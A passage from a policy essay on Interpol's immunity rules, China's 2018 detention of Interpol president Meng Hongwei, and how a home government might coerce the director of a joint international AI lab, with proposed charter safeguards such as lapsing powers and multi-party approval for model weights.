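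The agreement enters into force thirty days after the fifth country deposits its ratification or accession with Interpol; signing is not enough. An Interpol spokesperson told Bromund that no country had deposited either by 19 June 2026. Serbia's parliament has published a law confirming the agreement, with no reservation in the law's own articles, but Serbia will count toward the five only once it deposits its ratification. There is no sign that five countries had made their deposits by the Hong Kong Assembly in December 2026.

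### Meng's journey under the agreement

Even if the agreement had been in force in 2018 and China had joined without reservations, Article 9 would probably not have protected Meng. It covers official activities and journeys to or from the place of an Interpol meeting, and he is not known to have gone to China for a meeting that September. The next Assembly was two months away, in Dubai. A trip home to see colleagues at the ministry, or for a personal visit, would not count.

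Meng's stop in Stockholm could matter only if he had gone there for an Interpol meeting. His flight to China might then have counted as a journey from that meeting, in which case police could not lawfully have arrested him at the airport. But this immunity would have ended with the journey. If he landed on 19 September and could still message his wife on the 25th, the authorities may have detained him after it ended.

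Article 8 might have been more useful. It requires states to facilitate the exit of Executive Committee members from their territory to attend Interpol's statutory meetings, and it makes no exception for a state's own nationals. In November 2018 Interpol could have told China that Meng, as president, was due at a statutory meeting in Dubai and that China had to help him leave. But "facilitate" is a weak requirement, and China could have replied that Meng no longer held the office.

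Article 9 is also most vulnerable to that reply. Committee members have immunity from arrest, but they keep only functional immunity once they lose their membership. Since the 2021 amendments, a member's term ends when his national post does. A government could therefore dismiss its official, notify Interpol and arrest him on the same day. In 2018 China could have withdrawn Meng as a delegate before detaining him, or waited for a week in which he had no Interpol business.

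If China had broken the agreement, Interpol or another member state could have taken China to binding arbitration under Article 16, but Meng and his wife could not have. The existence of the case would normally have been confidential, so his family might never have learned that anyone had acted for him. This would still have been better than the situation in 2018, when Interpol had no agreement with China to enforce.

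### The dispute over the agreement

The people who wrote and promoted the agreement were mostly concerned with other dangers. Katzenberg and Kuthiala argue that dependence on the host state left officials vulnerable everywhere else, and that hostile lawsuits could be used to coerce staff or retaliate against them. They add that Interpol does not issue the UN's special travel document, so its staff need other help to cross borders quickly during a crisis. A common treaty would spare Interpol from negotiating separately with each country.

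These are good reasons to have an agreement, but the defenders of this one overstate what it does. The two lawyers write that it guarantees staff entry and exit without visa denials or travel bans, but Article 8 only requires states to facilitate travel and handle visa applications quickly under their own law. Interpol tells the public that the immunities are not diplomatic and do not extend to private conduct. That is true of most of its staff, but the Secretary General receives the immunities of a head of mission, and no state party may arrest a committee member on his way to a meeting, even for a private crime.

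Bromund and Grossman want countries to refuse to sign the agreement, mainly because Article 4 makes Interpol itself immune from legal process, with narrow exceptions. They have few objections to the protection of individuals. Someone who loses a job or a bank account because of an abusive red notice could not use any of the Article 4 exceptions. The agreement sends such complaints to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an internal body that can have data corrected or deleted but cannot award compensation. The Commission is also slow; in 2024, 30 per cent of requests for deletion took more than nine months.

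Bromund and Grossman worry more that Interpol reforms only under legal pressure. In 2015 it paid a net €1.5 million to settle a case brought by Indonesians who were the subject of a red notice. Within a year it created a team to screen notices and made the commission's decisions binding on its staff. The timing supports their argument but doesn't prove it, because Interpol was already modernizing and the investor Bill Browder was campaigning publicly against Russia's use of notices. The English barristers Stephen Bailey and Courtney Grafton, whom Bromund and Grossman quote, call the agreement a sensible next step. They expect that national courts could still set aside Interpol's immunity if the commission failed to provide an effective remedy. Bromund and Grossman reply that each country that signs makes this harder by implicitly accepting that the commission works.

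The personal immunities could also be abused. Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, an Emirati general, was Interpol's president from 2021 to 2025. In France, two British men accused him of being responsible for their torture in the United Arab Emirates, which denied the accusations. The headquarters agreement has an exception for crimes, so it would not necessarily have prevented his arrest in Lyon. Article 9 of the General Agreement has no such exception, so police in any other country that joined that agreement could not arrest a president travelling to an Interpol meeting, even on strong evidence of torture. Nobody would have clear authority to waive his immunity.

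Naming a body that can waive a committee member's immunity would reduce this danger without exposing a president to his own government, as long as that government could not waive the immunity alone. Bromund and Grossman's objection to Article 4 would remain, but it is a separate issue, because a treaty could leave Interpol open to lawsuits over red notices and still forbid a state to lock up Interpol's president.

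## How a government could coerce a national who directs a joint AI lab

Immunity matters to a joint AI lab only if some government has both a reason and the means to coerce its director. People who have planned such labs have written a good deal about spies and thieves, but hardly anything about a director pressured by his or her own government.

### The director in plans for joint labs

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched a joint non-profit AI research lab, the European Future AI Initiative. It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The countries also plan to give it 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 of them nonstop. Work is expected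 to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research*, so the lab will soon need a director.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, advised on that choice before the launch. Its *Frontier AI initiative* called for a leader with both technical credibility and political acumen, and warned that the lab's research would attract espionage and theft. The advice does not cover the leader's nationality or what to do if a government pressured that person.

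*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the same think tank, proposes a much larger lab, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. A board with one political representative from each member country could appoint and replace the Executive Director. The Executive Director would lead four other directors and could hire, dismiss and overrule them. The board would stay out of daily business but would have to approve major decisions to scale up or release a model.

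The proposal for the joint lab deliberately puts politicians on the board, on the grounds that AI is political anyway and a neutral-looking board would invite governments to seek influence covertly. A government could also gain covert influence by threatening the director, yet the governance chapter discusses neither the director's nationality nor coercion. Discussing them may have seemed unnecessary, since the first members would be EU countries, their close neighbours and partners such as Britain and Canada.

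An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), put more weight on security. It described a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Researchers would undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for breaking their nondisclosure agreements. The lab would choose them for their expertise, but would also consider conflicts of interest, security and the mix of nationalities. The proposal did not describe a director or discuss pressure from a home state.

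Background checks offer little protection against this kind of coercion. They can uncover a researcher's debts or a second employer. They will also turn up parents and siblings in the home country, but nearly every candidate has relatives there, so a lab that rejected people for this reason would have few left to choose from. The home state also keeps many of the police and tax records the checks rely on, which gives it some influence over who passes.

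In January 2026, the research group Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a plan for an international project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members and would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

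This plan has no director either; the nearest equivalent would be the head of the company under contract. Forethought wants the United States to "call the shots day to day", so the US government would have little need to coerce that person over ordinary business. It would gain more from coercion over major decisions, where the other founders could outvote it. If the company head secretly gave it a copy of the weights, those votes would matter much less.

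### A more powerful office than Meng's

Meng's office gave him little that a government could use. The Executive Director in *Building CERN for AI* would have far more:

| | President of Interpol in 2018 | Executive Director in the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How chosen | General Assembly elected one of its own delegates | Board of member countries appoints |
| Main work | Chaired the Assembly and the Executive Committee | Runs the lab |
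| Power over staff | None | Hires and dismisses the other four directors |
| Major decisions | One of 13 votes on the committee | Board must approve major scaling and releases |
| Secrets | Depended on what the staff shared with him | Could overrule the directors of research and security |

Actual access to the model weights would depend on the lab's security rules, which Petropoulos and colleagues leave for later. But the director's power over staff could undermine almost any rule. The Director of Security would be well placed to notice the director copying files or giving a stranger access to the machines, but the director could dismiss him or her for objecting.

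Petropoulos and colleagues propose a partial check. A board of outside experts that does not answer to the Executive Director would audit how the lab applied its security rules. The member countries' board would also receive quarterly reports, though the director's own team would write them. AI can change a lot in three months, and a director who was hiding something would have time to prepare.

A coerced director might also be able to block reform. Petropoulos and colleagues want a plan for tightening governance as AI becomes more powerful. In one passage, both the member countries' board and the Executive Director must approve it, while in another the board could make the final decision. If the director had a veto, a home state that benefited from loose rules could coerce him or her into using it.

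### Removal, obedience and disclosure

A home state could use its power over a director to remove the person from office, influence the lab's decisions, or learn the lab's secrets.

China's detention of Meng removed him from Interpol's presidency. Removing the director of a joint lab would disrupt its work, especially in the middle of a long training run or a dispute over whether to release a model. A government might want to do this if the director had refused its requests or if it wanted the lab to fall behind. But the removal would be obvious, and a deputy could take over, as Kim Jong-yang did at Interpol.

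A director who stayed in office and obeyed would usually be more useful to the home state than one it detained. The state could ask the director to hire a particular engineer, postpone a safety test, favour a training run that suited its own industry, or give a visiting team more access than it needed. Directors make such decisions regularly and often have good reasons for unpopular ones, so colleagues who disagreed would be more likely to suspect bad judgment than coercion.

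A government could force a director to disclose more than the model weights. The director would probably also know how the lab trained its models, what unreleased ones could do, where its security was weak and what the other member countries were planning. Interrogators can ask about these things even after the director has lost the job, so by detaining a director, a government could both remove the person and learn the lab's secrets. How much it gained would depend on how much the lab kept secret. The European Future AI Initiative has promised open science, and a government would not need to steal a model it could download for free, but even an open lab has unpublished results and passwords.

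The public record shows that China removed Meng from Interpol's presidency. There is no public evidence that he gave China any of Interpol's secrets or did its bidding as president. Investigators could have questioned him about Interpol during his months in custody, but nobody outside China knows whether they did.

### Why successful pressure stays hidden

The public cases are a misleading sample. Meng, Liviu Bota, Dumitru Mazilu and Aydın Sefa Akay all became known because a government detained them or stopped them from leaving. An official who gives in to pressure goes back to work, so no relative reports a disappearance and no organization asks where its official is.

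The four public cases do not show whether hidden pressure is rare or common. If one pressured official in ten resists and becomes a public case while the other nine quietly comply, four cases mean that about forty officials were pressured. If every pressured official resists and becomes a public case, only four were.

Defectors occasionally reveal how governments use their nationals in international organizations. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, became an under-secretary-general of the United Nations in 1973 and, like all UN staff, promised not to take instructions from any government. In April 1978 he refused an order to return to Moscow for consultations and defected in New York. He later described Soviet colleagues in the UN Secretariat who had continued to work for their government, some of them as intelligence officers.

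Shevchenko had also been spying for the CIA. By his account, he had first asked to defect more than two years earlier, and the Americans had persuaded him to stay at the UN and pass them information. A foreign government can therefore also exploit an official, including one who is trying to escape his own government. Either way, a senior UN official was secretly serving a government while he appeared to be doing his job.

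His story shows that a senior official can secretly obey his government, but not how often this happens. The Soviet Union controlled the careers of its UN staff unusually closely, and a director recruited from a university or a private company would start out more independent.

### Custody, travel and family

The most forceful method is to detain the director during a visit home, and such visits would be hard to avoid. The director would have family occasions and conferences to attend, and because the home state would normally be a member of the lab, its ministers could also invite the director to discuss the budget. Bota's government used an equally ordinary pretext.

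Long custody attracts attention, which suits a government that wants to remove someone but not one that wants a lab director to obey quietly. An afternoon might be enough to secure that obedience. Officials could meet the director at the airport, explain what they wanted, hint at trouble for a relative's business, and let the director catch the evening flight. Nobody at the lab would know unless the director told them.

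Travel bans work in a similar way, and China tightened its control over AI specialists' travel in 2025 and 2026. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. By 2026, China was reportedly stopping senior AI engineers from going abroad for fear that Western companies would poach them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

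New exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 apply to people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten China's "industrial or technological security". ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech* (2026) described the targets as citizens who break the law in this way. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) described them as people "deemed" to endanger that security, which is closer to how the rules would work at the border. If suspicion is enough, officials can stop someone without first proving an offence.

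The part about technology trade could easily apply to a Chinese director of a joint lab. Someone qualified for the job would probably have worked at a leading Chinese company or institute, and officials could treat some of the knowledge they bring from there as an unlicensed export. Officials might sincerely believe this or use it as an excuse to keep the director from returning to the lab.

Two weeks later, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, who needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad even for a short trip. Bloomberg's sources said that the government had restricted leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026 and planned to add more people to the list.

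A permit system gives a government influence without an explicit threat. Each application gives officials a reason to talk to the family, and they can delay a decision until they get what they want. If China applied such a system to the relatives of a director abroad, the director might have to choose between keeping the government satisfied and seeing a spouse or child only in China, where officials could stop the director from leaving.

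These reports are about people who work in China's own industry, and the apparent aim of the rules is to keep their skills in the country. The reports do not show that China has used the rules to influence an international organization. According to Bloomberg, the restrictions may also push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers. Someone who had left years earlier with their immediate family would be harder to control, though their parents and siblings might still be in China.

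Governments have long used relatives in this way. Mazilu wrote that Romania had pressured both him and his family. After Shevchenko defected, his wife returned to Moscow and died there within weeks, reportedly by suicide. Meng's wife and children were in France, which may be one reason she could speak so freely.

Property is a weaker form of leverage, but it can affect a director who never goes home. AI specialists often own shares in companies they founded or worked for. A government could freeze the shares, open a tax inquiry, or cancel a contract with a brother's firm, and give an ordinary explanation for each.

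### Party discipline and legal duties

A director who belongs to the Chinese Communist Party would also remain subject to its discipline abroad, and Meng's case shows that an international post is no protection. Expulsion from the party might not matter to a scientist who intends to stay abroad, but it could end the career that an official on leave from a ministry expected to return to.

The Supervision Law, under which China detained Meng, also covers people outside the Party, including managers of state-run research bodies and others who perform public duties. A director who kept a chair at a Chinese state university, or a seat on a state company's board, could therefore be detained under liuzhi on a visit home. Lawyers could dispute whether running the lab itself counted as a public duty in China, but the supervision commission would decide first, and the director would have no lawyer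 while in custody.

A legal duty to assist the state could make obedience seem respectable. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. It makes no exception for citizens who work for international organizations. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches beyond China's borders, but an intelligence officer could still cite it to a director.

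China could pressure a director without such a law, as Romania's treatment of Bota shows. The law's effect may be mainly psychological. A director who would refuse to spy might agree to "cooperate", especially if the request was small and refusing seemed illegal.

Democracies impose duties of this kind too. A 2018 Australian law allows security agencies to require communications companies to help them access data, and makes it a crime to reveal the request without permission. Unlike a secret threat, these requests are subject to conditions and review. But a director under such an order could face the same conflict, because the home state would demand help and silence while the lab's rules would require the director to report the demand.

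### Pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States openly pressured its nationals at the UN in the early 1950s. A Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American staff about communist ties, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed employees who invoked their constitutional right not to answer. In January 1953 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked at the UN or wanted to, and had the results sent to the Secretary-General. Lie let the FBI take fingerprints and conduct interviews inside UN headquarters.

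The UN's administrative tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed employees in 1953. The United States opposed paying them compensation, but the International Court of Justice held the following year that the General Assembly could not refuse to honour the awards. The loyalty programme was still running in 1984, when a US appeals court held that it violated the free-speech rights of a doctor who had applied to work for the World Health Organization.

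A case at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, is more relevant to a joint lab because the agency's Director-General, Luther Evans, was himself American. Evans refused to renew the contracts of American staff who would not appear before a US loyalty board. The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled against him in 1955, and the International Court of Justice confirmed the next year that the tribunal's judgments were valid.

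Evans's motives are hard to judge. He had been Librarian of Congress and may have sincerely agreed with his government. He may also have worried about losing American money for UNESCO. Either motive could explain his decision without any threat. The employees he let go lost their jobs whatever his reason, and an outsider could not have told from the decision alone whether he acted from conviction, caution or fear. A joint lab would have the same difficulty if its director repeatedly sided with the home state.

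In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred US citizens and permanent residents from supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence, even if they lived abroad and worked for foreign companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule.

The rule was meant to slow China's chip industry, but a similar rule on advanced AI could force an American director to get a licence or resign. The government would have continuing influence over the director if it could attach conditions to the licence or refuse to renew it. Forethought mentions that other countries could similarly threaten to bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, to get the United States to join an international one.

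American courts can also put pressure on citizens abroad through their property. Harry Blackmer, an American oilman living in France, ignored orders to return and testify in a corruption case in the 1920s. A court held him in contempt and fined him $60,000, which the government could collect from property it had seized in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1932. Requiring testimony about corruption is a legitimate aim, but a court could use the same power against an American lab director who owns a house in the United States and has information the government wants.

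A government also has influence when it lends an official to an organization, an arrangement called secondment. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. His supervisors wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract end that December. The UN's administrative tribunal rejected his complaint, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error that would undo the tribunal's judgment. In *Qiu, Zhou and Yao* (1990), the same tribunal heard a secondment dispute between three Chinese staff members and the UN. A joint lab's director on loan from a national laboratory would be similarly exposed, because keeping the job might depend on the home state's consent.

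The American measures were much milder than what happened to Meng. The United States did not hold the UN employees in secret, and the employees could take their complaints to lawyers, tribunals and the press. Their cases show that a democratic government can also put its own security interests above an international organization's independence, though not that every government is equally likely to use force.

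### Objections

A home state could coerce the lab's engineers instead of its director. There are more of them, they attract less attention, and some would have direct access to the weights. An engineer may well be the better target for a government that wants to steal a model. But an engineer cannot appoint the Director of Security, decide which projects get computing time or represent the lab before its members. The director would still be the best target for a government that wanted influence over these matters, and could also put a cooperative engineer in the right job.

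A lab might also keep the director away from the most valuable material. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the members to agree. If this worked, threatening one person would not be enough to steal the model. But Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible", and the lab would also need to protect the weights while training and running the model. The director could still reveal research methods, or persuade the members that decryption was necessary.

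The most serious objection is that a member country would damage its own project by coercing the director. It would have paid for the lab and would want the results, and if the other members discovered the coercion, they might expel it or stop sharing their work. Many governments would probably leave the director alone for this reason, especially if they already received everything the lab produced.

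This objection depends on how likely the government thinks it is to be caught. Suppose it wants a copy of a model that it can keep even if the theft is discovered. Let *G* be the value of the copy, *L* the loss if others discover the coercion, and *p* the chance of discovery. Ignoring other consequences, the government gains from coercion when *G* is greater than *pL*. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the copy only has to be worth more than a fifth of the possible loss. The government would have less to gain from pressure that is useful only while it stays secret.

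A government may also not make this calculation as a single, careful planner. China detained Meng even though his presidency brought it prestige. The officials who investigate corruption or political disloyalty may not be the ones who care about an international post, and they may have more power. China lost the presidency but kept its Interpol membership and the use of Interpol's databases, and another Chinese official is now a vice-president. A government that looked at that outcome might expect few serious consequences for coercing the head of a joint AI lab, though the lab's other members could decide in advance to impose stronger ones.

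## Charter rules that would protect a joint AI lab

The founders of a joint AI lab can decide in its charter what will happen if a home state threatens or detains the director. If they wait until a director disappears, they will have to negotiate the rules with the government holding him or her. Meng's case suggests seven rules. Some already exist elsewhere, at least in part, and the others are inferences from what happened to him.

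| Rule | Origin | Harm it mainly addresses | Effect in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No national office | Existing charters, in part | Removal, obedience | China could not have ended Meng's term by withdrawing him as a delegate |
| Resignation confirmed in person | UN staff rules allow it; making it compulsory is inferred | Removal | The letter of 7 October would have had no effect |
| Powers lapse after lost contact | Existing charters provide deputies; the deadline is inferred | Obedience, disclosure | Powers would have ended on 27 September |
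| Several approvals for weights and releases | Published proposal | Obedience, disclosure | None, as Meng had no such powers |
| Immunity that binds the home state | Existing treaties, in part | All three | The detention would have broken a promise to Interpol |
| Residence and protection for the family | Existing treaties, in part; the advance guarantee is inferred | Obedience | Little, as France protected the family anyway |
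| Penalties for holding the director incommunicado | Interpol has a penalty for unpaid dues; applying one to detention is inferred | All three | China could have lost its vote in Dubai |

### No post at home

The charter could bar the director from holding any office in a national government, ruling party, state company or state university. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes, has rules that partly do this. Its founding treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires the prosecutor and deputy prosecutors to serve full-time and forbids them to act on outside instructions. Interpol, by contrast, has required its president to keep a national post since 2021.

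Under such a ban, Meng would have had to leave the ministry when he won the presidency in 2016. China could not then have removed him by dropping him from its delegation, but it could still have detained him and charged him over what he had done in his earlier posts.

A government can get around the ban by promising the director a job afterwards. A director on unpaid leave from a ministry holds no office there but still has reason to please it. The charter could therefore require a full resignation and bar the director from government work for two years after leaving the lab, while paying them a salary for that period. This would put off some good candidates, especially senior officials with the political experience a joint lab needs. Party membership is harder to deal with, because a Chinese candidate might find leaving the party more dangerous than staying in it.

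### Resignation in person

Under the second rule, a director's resignation would take effect only when the director confirmed it in person before the governing board, outside their home country and with none of that country's officials present. The United Nations can already require staff to resign in person, as it did with Liviu Bota. The lab's charter would make this compulsory and specify where it could happen.

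In 2017, Lebanon's president similarly insisted that his prime minister, Saad Hariri, resign in Lebanon. Hariri had announced his resignation from Saudi Arabia on 4 November, and some senior Lebanese officials accused the Saudis of forcing him. The Saudi government said he was free. President Michel Aoun replied that nothing Hariri said there reflected reality, because of his "dubious and mysterious situation", according to DW's *Lebanon demands Saudi Arabia return Hariri* (2017). Aoun still insisted on a resignation in Lebanon after Hariri had reached France, as DW's *Lebanon's Hariri to return to Beirut* reported. Hariri presented his resignation in Beirut on 22 November but agreed to wait at Aoun's request, according to DW's *Saad Hariri postpones resignation as Lebanese prime minister* (2017).

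This doesn't prove that the Saudis had forced him, since Aoun may have persuaded him to change his mind. But the rule doesn't require proof of duress, because it lets an official decide again in a place where he can safely refuse. Hariri could do that in his own country, but a lab director under pressure from his home state would need to be somewhere else.

At Interpol, the rule would have invalidated Meng's resignation letter but not saved his presidency, because China had also withdrawn him as a delegate. A lab could avoid this problem by not tying the director's job to a national post. The main difficulty would then be that the director's home state might never let the director appear, leaving the post filled on paper for years. The charter could let the board appoint a successor after six months, on the stated ground that a government was preventing the director from serving, and keep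 paying the director's salary to the family. The rule can also fail if the director appears but has a parent in custody at home. The board can ask about this in private but cannot protect the parent.

### Powers that lapse when contact is lost

Existing bodies have rules for replacing an absent leader, but these often don't specify when an absence begins. Kim Jong-yang stood in for Meng under Interpol's General Regulations, which also let the highest-ranking official take over from the Secretary General if the Executive Committee does not object. Neither rule sets a deadline or requires a substitute of another nationality. The regulations also require the president's assent before the Secretary General convenes an extraordinary session, which could cause delay if the president is missing. To avoid this, a joint lab's charter should let the board meet without the director's permission.

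The ICC has a better arrangement for substitutes. Its prosecutor and deputies must all have different nationalities, and each deputy may do anything the prosecutor may do. Prosecutor Karim Khan, who is British, went on leave in May 2025, and his deputies from Senegal and Fiji ran the office from then on, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. In July 2026, 82 of the court's 125 member states voted to remove him over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). The deputies stayed in charge, according to *International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims* (So, 2026). An office can therefore run for more than a year under deputies, though unlike in Meng's case, everyone knew where Khan was and his home state had not caused his absence.

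A joint lab could add an automatic deadline. If the director did not speak to a designated colleague for 48 hours, all of his or her powers would pass to a deputy of another nationality. The lab would block the director's passwords, and staff would ignore any instruction in the director's name. Suppose this rule had applied to Meng and he had been running a lab. Daily Maverick was among the outlets that gave 25 September 2018 as the date of his last message, which leads to this timeline:

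- 25 September: Meng sends his last message.
- 27 September: his powers lapse and the deputy takes over.
- 5 October: Interpol learns from the media that he is missing.
- 7 October: his resignation arrives.

Under this deadline, Meng would already have been without powers for ten days when his resignation arrived. An order to copy the model weights, sent in his name on 1 October, would have had no effect. The deadline has to be automatic because, for the first eight of those days, nobody at headquarters would have known he was missing.

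The rule would have done very little for Meng himself. He would still have been in custody on 27 September, without a lawyer, and his wife would still not have known where he was. His captors might have had less reason to press him for passwords that no longer worked, but they could still have questioned him about everything he remembered.

The lab would also have been exposed until the deadline passed. If officials detained Meng when he landed on 19 September and let him keep using his phone, the countdown would not have started for another six days. A text message shows only that somebody has the phone, so the lab should count only live conversations with a colleague who knows the director well as contact. Meng's knife emoji to his wife suggests that a director and the lab could also agree on a phrase that would immediately suspend the director's powers. Interrogators might learn of the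 phrase, so the lab could not treat its absence as proof that the director was safe.

A simpler rule would suspend the director's powers before every visit to the home state and restore them after the director had returned and met a board member alone. Under this rule, Meng's powers would have been suspended by 19 September, at least eight days earlier than under the 48-hour rule. Because the suspension would apply to every visit, it would not imply that the lab suspected anything. At the meeting, the director could report a threat without being punished for receiving it. The meeting would make it riskier for the government to pressure the director quietly during a short visit, but a frightened director might still say nothing.

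False alarms are the main drawback of a short deadline. A director might fall ill, lose a phone or go hiking. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that an innocent 48-hour silence would begin, the lab could expect one about every three years. A one-week limit would produce far fewer, and it would still have ended Meng's powers on 2 October, three days before Interpol heard that he was missing. But a week is a long time for someone else to have a director's access. The shorter limit is worth an occasional false alarm as long as the suspension is easy to reverse and carries no stigma.

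A government that preferred the deputy could also cause the lab head's absence on purpose. So the deputy should be able to run the lab and pause its work, but not release a model or change the security rules until the board has met.

### Several approvals for weights and releases

A deadline helps only if the director disappears. A director who gives in to pressure and goes back to work misses no calls, so the lab also has to limit what one person can do in secret. It can require several people to approve any access to the weights and any release of a model.

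Under Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among nine founding members, four refusals would be enough to prevent decryption. Forethought mainly wanted to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the arrangement would also stop a coerced director from handing the weights over alone. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. It makes sense to require more agreement for a release than for a shutdown, because the lab can restart its machines but cannot take back a copied model.

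Governments cannot approve every routine use of the weights, so a lab would need a second arrangement among its own senior staff. Suppose that three of five people must approve, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being under some government's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are is

10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one person could approve alone. The same calculation gives the chance that legitimate work stops because three of the five cannot be reached, if each is unavailable a tenth of the time.

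The result depends on the five approvers being independent. If three of them came from the same country, its government could pressure all three, so the charter should allow at most one approver of each nationality. The board should appoint and dismiss them, because a coerced director with that power could replace anyone who objected. Even then, busy approvers may sign whatever a respected director puts in front of them, so they would need enough time and technical knowledge to question a request.

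Shared approval also does not stop thieves who bypass the approvers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that developers may be unable to prevent well-resourced states from stealing weights without government help. In a joint lab, the government with the most expertise might be the director's home state. The lab could accept that government's help securing the buildings and networks but bar its staff from approving access.

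### Immunity and a fast waiver

The charter could give the director personal immunity in every member state, including the director's own, for the whole term and even on private trips. Only the board could waive it. The ICC's founding treaty gives the prosecutor the privileges of a head of a diplomatic mission, but only when on the court's business, according to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*. Interpol's General Agreement of 2025 has a similar limit, so it probably would not have protected Meng.

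A lab's charter would also have to deal with withdrawal and reservations. A state can leave the General Agreement six months after giving notice, and a home state could withdraw or enter a reservation to remove its national's immunity. The charter could forbid reservations to the immunity article and keep a serving director's immunity in force until their term ends, even if the home state left the lab.

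If China had accepted such a rule, it could not lawfully have detained Meng without first asking Interpol to waive his immunity. It might have detained him anyway, as Turkey did with Aydın Sefa Akay. But Stock could then have protested that China had broken a treaty, without having to comment on whether the bribery charges were true.

The case of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the former governor of Latvia's central bank, suggests that an organization can protect an office without protecting a criminal. This addresses an objection many people would raise, that such an immunity could shelter a director who had taken bribes. As governor, Rimšēvičs also sat on the European Central Bank's Governing Council. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office barred him from his duties and from leaving the country without permission while it investigated him for bribery.

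A central bank governor in the EU can challenge a removal directly before the Court of Justice of the European Union, whereas challenges to national measures normally go to a national court first (Smits, *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*). Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and the European Central Bank each brought a case, so the institution did not have to rely on an official under investigation to defend its independence. The Court asked whether there were sufficient indications of serious misconduct, but Latvia supplied no such evidence in writing or in the documents it sent after the hearing. In February 2019 the Court therefore annulled the ban on him performing his duties (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019), but left the criminal investigation alone.

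The prosecution continued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-3/20 LR Ģenerālprokuratūra* (2021) on how far immunity protected a governor in his position. It held that corruption is never an official act, so functional immunity does not cover it. Where immunity does apply, only the European Central Bank may waive it, and must do so unless the EU's interests preclude it. Investigators may collect evidence and serve an indictment in the meantime. The Court added that states may not bring abusive prosecutions to put pressure on EU officials, even over acts that immunity does not cover.

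A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*. Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026. He still denies the charges. The 2019 ruling found only that Latvia had not justified keeping him from his work; it did not find him innocent.

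The Court took a year to rule on the ban. That would be too slow for a lab, and personal immunity would make the delay worse, because the home state could not arrest the director in the meantime. A lab could set deadlines of its own, for example:

1. The home state's prosecutor sends the board the charges and the main evidence. The director's powers pass to the deputy the same day. The director may go to the host state, which promises to extradite him or her if the board waives immunity.
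2. Within three days the director receives the evidence and has a lawyer of his or her own choice, whom the lab pays if necessary.
3. Within two weeks three independent judges, none of them from the home state, hear both sides and decide whether there are sufficient indications of a serious crime.
4. Within three weeks the board votes, without the home state. If the judges have found enough evidence, the board must waive immunity unless two-thirds of the voting members decide that this would damage the lab's independence. It gives its reasons in writing.
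5. The waiver covers only the listed charges, and only while the director can see lawyers and family and an observer from the lab can attend the trial.

The evidence test and the presumption in favour of a waiver come from the two European rulings. The right to see and answer the evidence has a precedent in the ICC's rules on removing a prosecutor. Public.Law's *Rome Statute* gives the accused a full opportunity "to present and receive evidence". The deadlines and the conditions on the waiver are inferences from Meng's case.

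If China had held bank records showing that Meng took bribes, this procedure would have delayed his arrest by about three weeks, and the public would have had a better reason than his guilty plea to believe the charges. If China had refused to show any evidence, he would have stayed free. If a prosecutor reasonably refused because disclosure would endanger a witness, the judges could read the evidence in private and give the director's lawyer a summary.

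The procedure cannot prevent a government from singling out a guilty director for political reasons. The board would normally have to waive immunity, and the director would then depend on the fifth step for a fair trial. The procedure also lets a hostile government suspend a director for three weeks with a false accusation. The judges could reduce that risk by rejecting an obviously baseless request within a day or two and restoring the director's powers.

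### The family

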